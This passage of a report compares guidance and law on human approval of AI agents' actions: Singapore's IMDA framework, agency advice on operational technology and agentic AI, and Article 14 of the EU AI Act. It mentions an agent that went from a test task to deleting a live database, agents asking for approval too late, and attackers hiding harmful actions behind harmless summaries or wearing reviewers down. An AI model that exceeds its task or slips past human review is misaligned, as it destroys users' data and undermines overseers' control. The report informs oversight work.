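The May revision added two ways to detect reviewers who approve by habit. Companies can track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping but, as with Claude Code's users, doesn't prove it. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', but if most reviewers approve by habit, this method will flag the careful ones.

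Conventus Law notes that following the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### Computers that control machinery

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as power station controls or building fire controls. A wrong command to such a system can injure people as well as destroy data.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this technology, because a model can invent a plausible answer and mislead the operators who rely on it.

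"Safety" here means physical safety, so the agencies aren't ruling out language models altogether. They expect companies to use them mostly on the business side, perhaps with data exported from the control systems. They also advise limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest bringing in a person at predefined points, for example when a reading crosses a safety limit.

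That person needs to be able to check the AI's output against other evidence. The agencies recommend training staff to use separate sensors, or their own senses, and to know what to do when the AI is wrong. This is more demanding than Microsoft's approval screen for Azure, where the agent supplies all the evidence.

The agencies also want companies to be able to work without the AI:

- Any process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.
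- The company should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before that happens.
- Its safety and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

Like Bainbridge, the agencies warn that relying on automation erodes the skills needed for manual control. The fallback also must not depend on the automation that has failed, as many of Amazon's repair tools did in the DynamoDB outage.

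The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside software lasting access to the network. An agent that receives only exported data can't switch anything off, even if a careless reviewer approves the action. This design is safer than an approval gate, but someone else has to carry out every urgent action. According to the document, all actions under it are voluntary.

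### Newer advice on agents

Six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published broader advice in May 2026. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, rules out using one to repair a live customer database.

The same document recommends human approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The agencies want to stop an agent with a low-risk job from moving on to something riskier without anyone's agreement. The agent at PocketOS did this when it went from a routine test task to deleting the live database.

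This advice is stricter than most companies' practice because it includes system resets. The invented shop's restart at three in the morning could need approval, while Google is trying to automate such routine repairs. But the agencies also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a company could argue that a small restart isn't high-impact.

They also advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is needed. Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents often asked too late supports this. They recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. This matters in incident response because the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent or an intruder did.

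In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied similar advice to cyber defence. It suggests starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy, and keeping human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Whoever supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

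- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A separate article requires the company using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

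A self-healing system with a good stop button could meet these duties without asking for approval before it acts, but a stop button is little use against a fast, permanent deletion. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that irreversible actions need prior approval. However, the article contains no general rule requiring it.

These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the high-risk rules will start in 2027 or 2028, depending on the kind of system.

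An incident-response agent could be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, which Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes cloud services and data centres, but an agent that works on a cloud service isn't automatically a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines require a safety component to have a direct protective function and exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity.

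| What the agent is for | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Restarting a cloud company's overloaded database | Probably not, because this restores a service without directly protecting people or equipment |
| Disconnecting hacked computers | No, if the agent is used only for cybersecurity |
| Controlling the fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes, as the Act's preamble gives such systems as an example |
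| Cutting the power to an overheating transformer | Probably, because this directly prevents a fire |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure depends on physical protection, but most of the irreversible harm in software outages is lost or leaked data. Google's AI Operator and Microsoft's Azure agent would therefore probably fall outside Article 14 for most of their work, even if a mistake could destroy a customer's data.

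Adding a human approval step doesn't take an agent out of the high-risk category. Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines its class, whether or not a person is involved. This could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, also calls for a "targeted" notion of a safety component, so the guidelines drafted in May may need revising.

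### Disconnecting a substation

Suppose a power company's agent finds signs of an intruder on the computers that control a substation and proposes shutting down that part of the computer network. The electricity would keep flowing, but the control room could no longer see or operate the substation's switches. If a storm brought down a power line, an engineer might have to drive there to cut the current. But if the computers stay connected, the intruder might open the switches and black out a town.

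| | Should a person approve? | What the person needs | Is the company bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Yes, because the stakes are high | A clear request and the expertise to judge it | No |
| Guidance on operational technology | Yes, because losing remote control affects physical safety | Independent evidence and a way to run the substation by hand | No |
| May 2026 guidance on agents | Yes, and the task may be too risky for an agent at all | The power to interrupt the agent as well as refuse | No |
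| Article 14 of the AI Act | No, if the agent is used only for cybersecurity | Nothing under this article | Not by this article |

As with the hospital's monitors, the approver should be someone who knows the equipment, in this case a control-room engineer.

The voluntary texts are less useful if the engineer doesn't answer. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when approvers are unreachable. This default is right for deleting a database, but here it would leave the intruder connected. Under the May guidance, agents should similarly stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. Neither text covers what to do when waiting could itself cause irreversible harm.

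The power company's engineers could authorise software in advance to immediately block traffic from the offices to the substation, while leaving the control room's own connection open. Whether that satisfies the May guidance depends on what "prior human approval" means. A standing approval for one exact action arguably qualifies, and engineers can give it after checking what the substation needs. But the agencies also recommend checkpoints within the agent's work, which suggests that they want a new approval each time.

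If the company also intended the agent to cut the current when a fallen line could electrocute somebody, the agent would have a direct protective function and would no longer be used only for cybersecurity. From December 2027 it would probably be high-risk, and its operators would need to be able to override and stop it, though the law would still not require them to approve each disconnection.

### Too many actions to approve

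More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Its companion report on agents warns that approval of each action is already under strain. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that people should be sent only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue by deliberately wearing reviewers down, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

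These companies sell agents, and customers may use agents more if they have to approve fewer actions. But Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and practitioners' accounts support the same conclusion. In an Anthropic study cited in the companion report, experienced users approved actions automatically more often but interrupted the agent more often too, so they may have changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising.

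The contributors suggest matching oversight to risk and reversibility. They also suggest that people review a plan or a batch of actions, or watch the agent as it works. The official texts already allow for some of this. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight is impractical at scale, and both IMDA and the security agencies ask for approval only for selected actions, so a company that follows them doesn't have to interrupt an engineer for every log search.

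However, asking for approval less often doesn't ensure that people catch the dangerous requests, as Yan's experiment showed. Article 14 requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but a person who knows about the bias can still approve the wrong deletion. IMDA recommends training reviewers and testing whether an agent asks for approval when it should, but that test doesn't measure whether the reviewer then decides correctly.

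None of these texts sets a maximum miss rate for human reviewers or directs companies to measure the actual rate. The May guidance comes closest by recommending regular assessments of whether an agent can get past human review. A power company could do this with Anthropic's method by planting a dangerous disconnection request in an emergency drill.
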